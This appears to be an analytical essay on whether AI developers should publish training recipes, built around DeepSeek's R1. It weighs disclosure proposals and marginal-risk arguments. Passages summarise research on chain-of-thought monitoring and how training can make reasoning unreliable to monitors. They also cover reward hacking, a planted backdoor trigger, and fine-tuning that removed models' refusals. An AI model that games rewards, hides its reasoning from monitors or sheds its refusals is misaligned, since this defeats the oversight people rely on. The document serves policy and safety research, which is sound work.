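Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust should come from independent examination of the evidence rather than from a developer's assurances. It calls for giving researchers the data, code, checkpoints, evaluations and training process, which is much more than DeepSeek released. EleutherAI similarly describes its purpose as making AI systems legible, reproducible and safer.

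Both groups accept that openness could be harmful at some scales. EleutherAI's early essay *Why release a large language model* defended releasing a model like GPT-3 partly because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. EleutherAI added that it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that the Swiss-led team behind the fully open Apertus models makes versions of each release candidate with the refusals removed and gives them to outside evaluators.

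Openness can also bring financial benefits. Ai2 says it does not aim to make profits, but Ai2 (2025) reports a joint award of $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train models. According to VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*, Noah Smith, one of Olmo's lead researchers, said that companies can trust Olmo 3 because the published data lets them confirm that it was not trained on anything it shouldn't have been. In *Why I build open language models*, on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo, writes that he expects open models to shift profits from the largest platforms to the makers of products.

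Large companies can gain more. According to the 2025 safety report, firms that release open weights often see their tools become industry standards. They can build outsiders' improvements into their own products for free and hire people who already know their technology. A widely copied recipe could bring some of the same advantages. These interests don't invalidate the argument for scrutiny, but they give developers a reason to publish whatever attracts users, which may not be what an auditor most needs.

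### Whether the weights would be enough

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still see little need for recipes, because most safety work is done on a model's weights. In an early essay, EleutherAI asked for "the actual underlying model" so that researchers could study its internal workings. According to the 2026 safety report, open weights alone let more people evaluate a model and test it for vulnerabilities. Even the Apertus team's test for hidden abilities needs only the weights, so an outsider could run it on R1 without reading DeepSeek's paper.

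The objection is right about the number of studies, and supporters do better to concede it. Their reply is about what the remaining studies investigate. A tester with the weights can establish that a model behaves badly, but a developer who wants to avoid the fault next time has to know which stage of training produced it. The reply is stronger for closed models, because outsiders don't have the weights. They could learn something about such a model from a description of its training method, without anyone being given a copy to misuse.

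### Help for competitors

The details an auditor needs are often useful to rival developers too. The more components a developer releases, the easier it is for others to reproduce the model, according to the OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a guide for policymakers. A description of the rewards DeepSeek used to train R1 helps both people looking for weaknesses and people building a similar model, and DeepSeek can't choose who reads it.

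EleutherAI once wrote that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3's release happened when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. EleutherAI gave no measurement to support the figure and used it to argue that releasing weights afterwards would do little further harm. Taken at face value, though, the claim implies that publishing methods is the dangerous step, which is a stronger position than most opponents take.

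The R1 paper helped imitators by narrowing down the ways o1 might work. Supporters can reply that OpenAI had already given away the main secret by launching o1, which proved that reasoning models were possible, but the launch didn't show outsiders how o1 worked. Supporters therefore can't plausibly claim that the paper's help to imitators was negligible, and have to argue that the scrutiny is worth it.

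### Recipes without data

DeepSeek published its recipe without the full training data, so nobody can repeat the training exactly. Releasing code may not make that possible either. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about pretraining, uses criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard for AI companies. A developer meets the criterion for code by releasing software that others can use to train and run the model, even if the developer used different software internally.

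Other laboratories can test a claim about a training method without copying the original run exactly. If they apply DeepSeek's rewards to different problems and a different base model and still get a strong reasoner, that is better evidence for the method than a perfect rerun would be, because it rules out some peculiarity of DeepSeek's data as the explanation. But following the recipe can't confirm claims about R1 itself, such as the claim that DeepSeek removed the test questions from its training data.

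Ai2 cites three groups of outside studies, on clinical bias and knowledge cutoffs, on inflated benchmark scores, and on reasoning about drug names, and says that all of them needed a fully open model. Each group used Olmo's training data, which a recipe like DeepSeek's would not have provided.

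## The case for publishing some parts and withholding others

Anyone can read a published recipe, so a developer that wants to limit who sees certain details can leave them out and show them to a few people in confidence. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways of doing this. Most of them were thinking of weights, safety tests or chains of thought, so their proposals need some adapting to apply to a recipe like DeepSeek's.

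The idea has two precedents. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and published a paper describing it, but released only the smallest of four versions because it feared misuse. It released the others in stages, ending with the largest in November. By then two graduates of Brown University had trained and released their own version of similar size, so withholding the weights did little to stop people who could follow the description. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described structured access, in which a developer keeps a model on its own computers and lets outsiders use it through an interface that limits what they can do. A developer can't limit the use of a recipe this way, because anyone who has read it can use it without asking, so the developer can only choose who reads it.

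### Deciding component by component

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that the debate over open and closed models is too narrow. They consider the weights, code, training data, documentation and licence separately, and ask who can actually use each one. This depends on money and hardware, technical skill and tools, and how useful the component is once someone has it. DeepSeek-V3's weights are free to download, but they estimate that running the model locally takes eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost at least $256,000, not including servers.

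For recipes, the answers to the same questions are mildly encouraging. Any careful reader can look for weaknesses in a published method, while imitating it requires chips and a base model. However, the competitors that worry Bostrom and Clark already have both.

Solaiman and colleagues list benefits and risks of publishing each component, but they don't say which ones a developer should publish. For documentation, the benefits and risks are nearly the same. Details in a technical paper help scientists reproduce a result, and "the same details" help malicious actors reproduce components. Similarly, if training code depends on a company's private libraries, outsiders mostly can't run it, which hinders both copying and checking.

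### Confidential review of safety claims

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose requiring authors to list every claim that a powerful model is safe enough to release, state what evidence a reviewer would need to check it, and choose one of three levels of disclosure. NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences, and companies publish papers there making such claims, often without the material needed to check them.

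By default, a company would publish enough for others to rerun the test, including prompts, code and scoring rules. If publication would create a material risk, the company would show the evidence to a confidential panel and publish a summary with reasons for the redactions. If even the panel could not safely see the evidence, as with a working test of whether a model can help build biological weapons, the company could keep it secret but would lose credibility and could no longer use the claim to justify a release.

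The recipe serves as evidence for safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues write that to check a claim that training made a model less toxic, a reviewer would need the training configuration, the reward model, the evaluation pipeline and the base model. They add that developers almost never release the reward model or the pipeline. DeepSeek didn't release the reward model it used to make R1 safer. Under this rule, it could have shown the reward model to the panel without giving it to competitors.

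However, the rule would cover only papers that make safety claims about powerful models. One test is whether training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took less than half that. A paper on a smaller model would still be covered if it reported tests of dangerous abilities or argued that the model was safe to release. A paper that described a powerful training method without discussing safety would not be covered. The rule would therefore get more evidence from companies that want their safety claims believed, but it wouldn't prevent the publication of a dangerous recipe.

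Vishwarupe and colleagues propose starting with a checklist in the first year. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would handle at most five papers as a trial. In the third, NeurIPS would add public labels and penalties.

### Small models that stand in for large ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want governments to require any company that releases a leading model to also release a small "analog" with 0.5 to 5 per cent of the large model's parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data with the same objectives, then distil the large model into it. One to three months after the large model came out, the company would let anyone download the analog's weights, along with a description of its architecture and training, a general description of the data, and the training scripts or something equivalent. The company would withhold the large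 model's weights, its detailed data and its special optimisers.

The proposal depends on safety findings carrying over from small models to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on a model with half a billion parameters, in which researchers had planted a harmful behaviour set off by a trigger. The researchers found a change to the model's internal activity that suppressed the behaviour, then transferred it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to below 5. Another group transferred similar changes from models with one or three billion parameters to one with eight billion. These results are encouraging, but R1 is more than eighty times larger than the biggest of those models.

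DeepSeek's experience is a reason for doubt, because its early reinforcement learning failed on small models. An R1 analog could have anything from about 3 to 34 billion parameters, so it might be just as small. It might then learn to reason mainly by imitating R1, without the reinforcement learning in which faults such as reward hacking arise. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviours may appear only in large models, and they say that chain-of-thought reasoning still needs study. DeepSeek's own distilled models wouldn't qualify as analogs because they are built on Qwen and Llama, which had different pretraining data.

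Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian estimate that an eight-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, about 0.1 per cent of the cost they assume for a leading model. This comprises $70,053 for training from scratch, $12,290 for distillation, $8,603 for safety training and $1,813 for three years of hosting. The figure for training from scratch looks much too low. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so an ordinary model of that size would need about 7 × 10²³ operations to train on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3. At 400 trillion operations a second, this would take about 490,000 chip-hours, whereas the estimate allows 5,700. At the same hourly price, it would cost about $6 million. A company could spend less by using a fraction of the data, but the analog would no longer have the same training as the original. A company that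 spends a hundred million dollars on a model could still afford $6 million, so the error weakens the claim that analogs are nearly free more than the proposal itself.

A company would also reveal more of its recipe than Upadhyay and colleagues suggest. If it trains the analog with the same objectives as the large model and publishes scripts that let others repeat the training, those scripts reveal the objectives. Upadhyay and colleagues propose removing sensitive details from the documentation, but others couldn't reproduce much of the training from scripts that lack important details.

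### What training did to the chain of thought

Some of the clearest requests for partial disclosure concern the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain how training can make the chain unreliable evidence of a model's reasoning. A developer can affect the chain directly by rewarding it, for instance for being short or inoffensive. Training only the final answer to look good can also change the chain, because the same weights produce both. A company could therefore truthfully deny having rewarded the chain and still have affected it.

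Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, want developers to test how well a reader of a model's chain of thought can catch misbehaviour, and to publish the results, methods and limitations in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. The researchers make no recommendation about showing the chains to users, because a company whose chains are public may feel pressure to train them to look safe. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also supports publishing test results and declines to recommend publishing internal chains. Withholding the chains has a safety purpose here, although it also protects the companies from distillation.

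Test results don't show what the developer did in training. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of the published recipes for several open-weight models, found that many developers don't say whether their reward models are given the chain of thought. It calls on developers to be more explicit about the pressures they apply in training.

Anthropic has shown that a company can reveal little about its training and still be useful. It disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, whose weights it keeps private. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* uses the disclosure to criticise the company's procedures, and estimates that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the error.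 Competitors learn almost nothing from the figure. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that other parts of Anthropic's training affected the chain of thought more than the accident did, possibly including the examples that the model learned from before reinforcement learning. Outsiders would need much more of the recipe to check whether he is right.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, make the most detailed proposal. They choose five things from 21 candidates for developers to disclose at each release or every quarter. Four are results of tests that measure whether people can read the chain of thought, whether it reflects the model's actual reasoning, how often the monitor misses harmful behaviour, and how much reading the chain helps the monitor. The fifth is access to the raw chains and the relevant details of the model's architecture,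 which only governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders would get. Several developers have already shown raw chains to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, under agreed terms.

Davies and Bearman also considered measures of training pressure, but left them out of the five. Outsiders often can't verify such information, and companies are unlikely to give it because their training setup is commercially sensitive. Developers would therefore publish scores that can reveal a problem, but not the training details that could help explain it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. Press reports pointed to a new architecture that lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Someone trying to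 avoid the same decline in the next model has to know whether the architecture or the training caused it.

### Sorting the R1 paper

The table rates eight items from DeepSeek's account of R1, including the supplement, to show how far a developer could separate the two uses. The ratings are the author's own judgement, and someone else might well rate a few items differently.

| Item | Use to a safety researcher | Use to a competitor |
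|---|---|---|
| Reward for verified answers | Medium: shows what training encouraged | High: explains how to train a reasoning model |
| Rewards applied to the chain of thought | High: shows how far to trust the chain | Low: adds little to ability |
| Optimiser settings | Low: rarely explain a behaviour | High: save trial runs |
| Order of the training stages | High: suggests where a behaviour began | High: provides a plan to follow |
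| Failed attempts | Medium: reveal problems others may face | High: save whole experiments |
| Reports of reward hacking | High: identify a fault to test for | Medium: show which rewards to limit |
| Kinds and amounts of data | Medium: suggest gaps and biases | Medium: help in assembling a similar set |
| Safety tests | High: reveal known weaknesses | Low: don't help with training |

Safety tests are the easiest item to justify publishing, at least in summary. A full set of prompts that defeat a model's refusals would be harder to justify, particularly for an open-weight model, because DeepSeek can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

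Publishing which rewards were applied to the chain of thought is nearly as easy to justify. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety reward model scored the whole response, including the chain. Testers need to know this when they read R1's chains for harmful intentions, but a competitor can ignore it when trying to improve a model's mathematics.

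Optimiser settings are the best candidates for withholding because few auditors care about details such as DeepSeek's learning rate of three millionths, while competitors care about settings such as the clip ratio, which limits how strongly a single update can change the model. DeepSeek set it to 10 and warns that a lower value can stop the model learning from many tokens, while a higher one can make training unstable. Without that advice, an imitator would need time and chips to find a workable value by trial, but doing so is well within an experienced team's ability.

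The low rating in that row applies only to researchers who just read the recipe. A researcher who wants to retrain a model with one reward changed needs the settings as much as a competitor does.

### When one detail serves both uses

Five of the eight items are useful to both sides, so a developer can't just divide the list into items to publish and items to withhold. It can sometimes publish an item in less detail instead. DeepSeek, for example, could have left out the number of steps when it reported that long use of preference-based rewards led to reward hacking. Auditors would still know to look for that fault, but competitors would have to find the safe limit themselves. Anthropic's 8 per cent figure is similarly useful to an auditor and doesn't reveal the training method.

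Partial disclosure doesn't work for the most valuable item, the reward for verified answers. The idea is so short that any vaguer description would be either uninformative or harmful. Partial disclosure works best for the details that matter least to proliferation, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to preserve the safety margin.

A developer can instead keep the detail but limit who can read it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose this, as do Davies and Bearman. Every additional reader might leak the details, as the RAND experts' worries about casual talk suggest, and Anthropic has cited the risk of leaks as a reason to be cautious about sharing architectures with evaluators. Solaiman and colleagues also warn that a company that picks outsiders by their field of expertise may miss unexpected contributions. People without access have to rely on the chosen reviewers' account of what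 they saw.

The remaining option is to delay publication by a few months, which could give defenders time to prepare, but only if they know roughly what is coming. From this point of view, DeepSeek published its R1 work in the wrong order, because the method came out about eight months before the extended safety evaluation. A developer following the ratings above would have published the safety tests and the pressures on the chain of thought on the first day, and the settings and failed attempts later or not at all.

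### Who decides

At present the developer decides what to withhold, and it has commercial reasons to call a detail dangerous when it is merely valuable. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let their panel reject such a claim, but the panel couldn't compel publication. If a paper's authors refused to disclose more, the conference's reviewers would give their safety claim less weight. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that few people are qualified to sit on the panel and that some of them have ties to the companies. They would therefore admit only independent academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, who would serve three-year terms and step aside from any case involving a collaborator from the previous five years. These precautions are sensible, but they further reduce the number of people who could serve.

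Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would make the openness of a model's weights depend on demonstrated safety. They point out that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. This problem is worse for recipes, because a single developer that explains a method ends the secrecy for all the others. Evaluators also can't demonstrate a recipe's safety by testing it as they would a model, because its results depend on the base model it is applied to, which may not exist yet.

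Enforcement is weak in most of these schemes. Upadhyay and colleagues would rely on fines and existing American and European law. Davies and Bearman hope that bad scores will embarrass companies into preserving readable chains of thought, but they acknowledge that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had reported the decline. NeurIPS could refuse a paper, but DeepSeek posted its account of R1 online without going through a conference or journal.

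All the proposals that deal with training methods or safety evidence aim to get companies to disclose more than they would like. DeepSeek, by contrast, is willing to publish more than some safety researchers think wise, and none of these proposals would give anyone the power to stop it from doing so.

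## What a recipe adds once the weights are public

DeepSeek released R1's weights and its training recipe on the same day. The recipe's marginal risk is therefore the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with the weights alone. The recipe adds almost no risk from someone who wants help with a crime, but it may add a lot from an organisation that wants to build something better than R1.

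### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method for judging open models around this idea. They were writing about weights, and they count a model as open even if its developer publishes nothing else. They complained that warnings about open models often left out the comparison. For example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet.

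Their method has six steps. An assessor names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then establishes how serious the risk already is without open models and what defences exist. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models increase the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

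They also tried the method on two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone can adapt an open image model to a particular person, and many of these models run on a phone. They made the first judgment in February 2024, before OpenAI released o1, and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers.

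To apply the method to a recipe, the assessor has to choose a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow either the present situation or a hypothetical one. DeepSeek's paper adds almost nothing for a fraudster if R1's weights are already public. It adds more when the baseline is a world with neither the weights nor the paper, because a capable reader could use the paper to train something like R1. EleutherAI's claim that the GPT-3 paper did nearly all the damage makes more sense against this second kind of baseline, since OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private. Some disagreements about recipes probably arise because people choose different baselines.

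The baseline for comparison also changes as new models are released. DeepSeek's V4 has already had reinforcement learning on reasoning, so R1's recipe adds less for someone who downloads V4 than it did in January 2025. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which is about weights, warns that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm a model could eventually cause, because people can keep modifying it. It also reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already available.

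Some objections to publishing recipes apply even when the marginal risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues cover deliberate misuse and explicitly leave out scenarios in which AI systems take over. Their method also doesn't address Bostrom's worry that developers with a narrow lead can't take precautions without losing it. Kapoor and colleagues add that the method provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

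### Who can use published knowledge

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, considered the publication of research in response to the argument over GPT-2. Researchers who published similar text generators had defended themselves with ideas from computer security, where publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because the software's maker can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI research works the same way.

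AI safety researchers first consider counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. They then consider whether attackers can use what they read, which requires understanding it and having whatever the publication doesn't supply, such as chips or engineering skill.

The same two factors apply to defenders, who also need a solution that works and that people will adopt. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, one building at a time. Defence is even harder in nuclear engineering, where publishing a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build better bunkers.

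R1's recipe falls between a software flaw and a centrifuge design in how much its publication helps defenders. It doesn't expose a specific weakness for them to fix, but they can use the ability it produces. A software company, for example, could train a reasoning model to find faults in its own programs before criminals do. Whether that makes the company safer depends on how fast it repairs the faults, which has little to do with who has read DeepSeek's paper.

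Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion covers only security, and they say economic and scientific benefits could still justify publication. They also leave out the structural effects of more actors having the technology, as does Kapoor and colleagues' method.

Their most useful idea for R1 is the "Goldilocks zone", the group of people skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to have found it themselves. Publication makes the greatest difference to this group, which varies with the part of the release. A scientific insight helps strong groups that narrowly missed finding it. Code helps less skilled groups, because skilled ones can write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford the training. By this reasoning, R1's weights matter most to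 individuals and small organisations, while its recipe matters most to good laboratories somewhat behind the leaders.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common defence of publishing, that another group would soon have published the same thing. If every group reasoned this way, everyone would publish. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt. Someone assessing marginal risk, by contrast, would have to include the other group's paper in the baseline. The difference matters for R1 because another company published a similar method in the same month.

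### Four routes to a reasoning model

In January 2025, a group that wanted a reasoning model could download one, distil one, follow DeepSeek's recipe or develop its own method. Scores on AIME 2024 allow a rough comparison, although they measure mathematical ability, not dangerous capabilities.

| Route | Model | AIME 2024, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading | R1, 671 billion parameters | 79.8 |
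| Distillation from R1 | Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 |
| Distillation from R1 | Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 |
| R1's recipe, applied by DeepSeek | Qwen, 32 billion | 47.0 |
| Separate development by Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 |
| Separate development by Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 77.5 |

Downloading the weights is the easiest route and gives the best result in the table. Even the seven-billion-parameter distilled model, which can run on a good home computer, beats the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with its own reinforcement learning.

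Distillation is cheap for someone who already has R1 and a smaller base model. DeepSeek's 804,745 training examples average 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them twice takes roughly 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1,150 chip-hours at 400 trillion operations a second. That costs about $2,300 at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek put the chip time for making the examples at $10,000. A competent team could therefore copy much of R1's reasoning into a model of this size for about $12,000 in computing, before paying its engineers. Clark thought this route made proliferation certain, and it doesn't require the recipe.

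Someone who has already downloaded R1 seems to have little reason to spend more on following the recipe, which would produce a weaker model.

But even a group that could never have trained R1 can gain something from the recipe that the weights alone don't provide, because it can combine the recipe with distillation. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, applying reinforcement learning to the distilled models brought significant further gains, though DeepSeek left that work to other researchers. A small laboratory can start with a free distilled model and use the recipe to improve it, perhaps on a kind of problem that R1 handles badly.

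The fourth route is independent rediscovery. Moonshot, another Chinese company, arrived at much the same simplified method as DeepSeek. Its report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), was published in the same month as the R1 paper. It describes a model that handles images as well as text, was trained with reinforcement learning, and roughly matched o1's AIME score. Moonshot did not use tree search, rewards for individual reasoning steps, or a value function, which is a second network that estimates how well an unfinished answer is going. DeepSeek had tried the first two and abandoned them, and its GRPO algorithm does not use the third.

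Parts of the method were also already public. DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B-Preview the same year, and in DeepSeek's tests it did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter model trained with R1's recipe.

This is strong evidence that a well-equipped company could find the method without DeepSeek's help, but much weaker evidence that anyone else could. Moonshot and Alibaba had skilled engineers and many chips, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging all possible wrongdoers by the most capable ones. Both companies could also see from o1 that reasoning models were possible. A small laboratory that learned the method from Moonshot's report would not have discovered it independently.

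If DeepSeek had withheld its R1 paper, many of its readers could have turned to Moonshot's, which considerably lowers the marginal risk of publishing it. That doesn't excuse DeepSeek under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, since Moonshot could have made the same argument about DeepSeek's paper. Both judgements seem right, because the marginal comparison measures what one paper changed, while the rule is a better guide to what developers should agree to do.

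### Misuse of R1 without its recipe

R1's safety training makes it refuse many harmful requests, so someone planning a crime has to get past the refusals. Within two weeks of R1's release, the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI tested how hard this was. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and three closed models whose developers let customers fine-tune them: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

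They scored each model on a standard set of harmful requests, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Before fine-tuning, the models refused nearly every request, and the highest score was 6 per cent. Afterwards, all four scored above 80 per cent. The fine-tuning required no knowledge of how DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason.

Murphy and colleagues tested the full R1 only with prompts meant to stop the models from refusing, without changing their weights. They found it somewhat less resistant than the other models, so its extra reasoning evidently didn't protect it.

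The results for the closed models suggest that in February 2025 a criminal didn't need open weights either. GPT-4o with its refusals removed was part of the baseline for R1. But Murphy and colleagues say that a simple filter on the models' answers would have defeated the attacks they used on the closed models, and a company can also withdraw fine-tuning altogether. DeepSeek can do neither for copies of R1 that other people run.

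High scores don't prove that a model would make a crime easier to commit. One version of the distilled R1 scored over 93 per cent, but the researchers read its answers and found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. They checked the main result by hand to make sure it didn't have the same fault. They describe the evidence on real harm as mixed, because people already have many ways to do the same damage without AI.

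Murphy and colleagues conclude that developers should assess any model that outsiders can fine-tune as if it never refused a request. Withholding the R1 paper would not have changed their results. Anyone who mainly fears that a criminal will use R1 is therefore worried about the release of its weights rather than the paper.

### What the R1 paper left out

Shevlane and Dafoe's second factor, whether readers can use what they read, depends on chips and money, but also on details nobody has written down. *DAPO* (2025), the best-documented attempt to repeat DeepSeek's result, shows this. Researchers at ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published the report on 17 March, eight weeks after R1.

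A ByteDance team applied GRPO to the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model that DeepSeek had used for its comparison. The team's first serious run scored 30 on AIME 2024, against DeepSeek's 47. The team blamed several problems, including unstable training, and cited seven other works whose researchers had similar difficulties. It suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its paper.

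One problem comes from the formula GRPO uses to score an attempt with reward *r* against the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73, so training makes it more likely, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. As the model improves, this happens with more problems, and the useful part of each batch shrinks. The ByteDance team discarded problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and kept sampling until the batch was full. This raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest single gain.

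Another problem was the clip ratio, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. At the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. This keeps unusual reasoning steps rare, and the model soon writes nearly identical attempts. ByteDance raised the upper limit to 0.28. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper had given the formula with a symbol for this setting but no value. DeepSeek later disclosed that it used 10 for R1, which is much further above the usual 0.2 than ByteDance's 0.28, though the best setting may differ between models.

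The other changes dealt with long answers. The first run had penalised any attempt that reached the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound. Ignoring those attempts raised the score from 30 to 36, and a penalty that grows gradually near the limit added three points later. The team also gave tokens in long answers the same weight as tokens in short ones, which added only one point but made training more stable.

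The final score of 50 slightly exceeded DeepSeek's 47, with half as many training steps. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the lead over DeepSeek is about one problem. The gap between 30 and 47 is about five problems, which is harder to dismiss as chance, but missing details may not explain all of it. DeepSeek trained on mathematics, code and science, whereas ByteDance used 17,000 mathematics problems, whose answers it had converted into whole numbers so that software could check them reliably. The ByteDance team also had some incentive to show a large gap, since its own contribution was to close it.

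DeepSeek's later disclosures make the suspicion about missing details more plausible. The R1 formula includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which the ByteDance team dropped because a model learning to reason has to change a great deal. DeepSeek eventually explained that it had kept the penalty but regularly replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. Its supplement gives a clearer example of a small setting with a large effect. On a mathematics test, the older algorithm PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one coefficient at its usual value of 0.95. PPO did nearly as well as GRPO once DeepSeek changed the coefficient to 1.0, so someone who didn't know about this change might have given up on PPO.

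Lacking this kind of practical knowledge slows imitators, but in this case it didn't slow them for long. A group in Hong Kong had a small-scale version of the method running within days, and ByteDance matched DeepSeek at a larger scale in eight weeks. ByteDance then published its algorithm, training code and problem set, so later imitators could start from working software. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's earlier claim that even a publication without code will often prompt further work that makes the knowledge easier to apply.

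Repeating ByteDance's training would still take a large budget, which a company could manage but a person with one graphics card could not. Each round used 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, and produced 16 updates. The training took half of DeepSeek's roughly 10,000 steps, or about 5,000 updates, which implies about 2.5 million attempts of up to 20,480 tokens each, not counting those the team discarded.

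The missing details also made DeepSeek's claims harder to check. A score of 30 could have meant that DeepSeek had exaggerated, that its data was better or that the replicators had made a mistake. An outside auditor with less skill than ByteDance's engineers might have stopped there and drawn the wrong conclusion. A developer that withholds its settings to slow down competitors will probably also cause honest attempts at verification to fail, and weaker teams may be stuck for much longer than eight weeks.

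### Who gains from each route

The table combines the four routes with Shevlane and Dafoe's factors for five kinds of user. The ratings are judgements, and the row for state programmes is the least certain because governments differ widely in skill.

| User | Downloading weights | Distillation | Following the recipe | Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | High: gets a capable model at once | Low: can download DeepSeek's distilled models | Low: lacks chips and skill | None: out of reach |
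| Small laboratory | High: can build on R1 | High: gets a good small model cheaply | High: can apply a method it might not have found | Low: can't afford many failed experiments |
| State programme | Medium: gets a model to use in private | Medium: gets a quick start | High if it trails the leaders, otherwise low | Medium: has money but perhaps not the people |
| Leading laboratory | Low: has its own models | Low: has stronger teachers | Medium: may save some experiments | High: can keep the method private |
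| Outside safety researcher | High: can test R1 directly | Medium: gets cheap models to study | High: can change a reward and retrain | Low: learns little about R1 |

A lone attacker gets nearly all the benefit from the weights, so withholding the recipe would accomplish very little against them. The recipe could matter more if someone else used it to train and release a more dangerous model, but the attacker would still benefit by downloading that model's weights.

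The users in the Goldilocks zone are small laboratories and state programmes that trail the leaders. Distillation gives them a model close to R1, but it doesn't show them how to get past R1 when a better base model arrives. The recipe does, so publishing it still adds some marginal risk after the weights are public. That risk depends on how many of these groups would otherwise have worked out the method themselves or read about it in Moonshot's report.

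Small laboratories and outside safety researchers have almost the same ratings. Both have modest budgets and enough skill to follow a good description, and some people belong to both groups.

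## Whether publication has shortened the safety margin

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, without explaining how it had trained it. DeepSeek published R1 and its recipe 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. In the meantime, OpenAI's rivals knew that reasoning models worked but had to find a method themselves. Critics of publication fear that recipes like DeepSeek's shorten such delays and so reduce the safety margin.

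In this case, secrecy didn't hold back a well-equipped company for long. DeepSeek also didn't need OpenAI's budget. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, speculatively estimates that training o1 took ten times as much computation as training R1.

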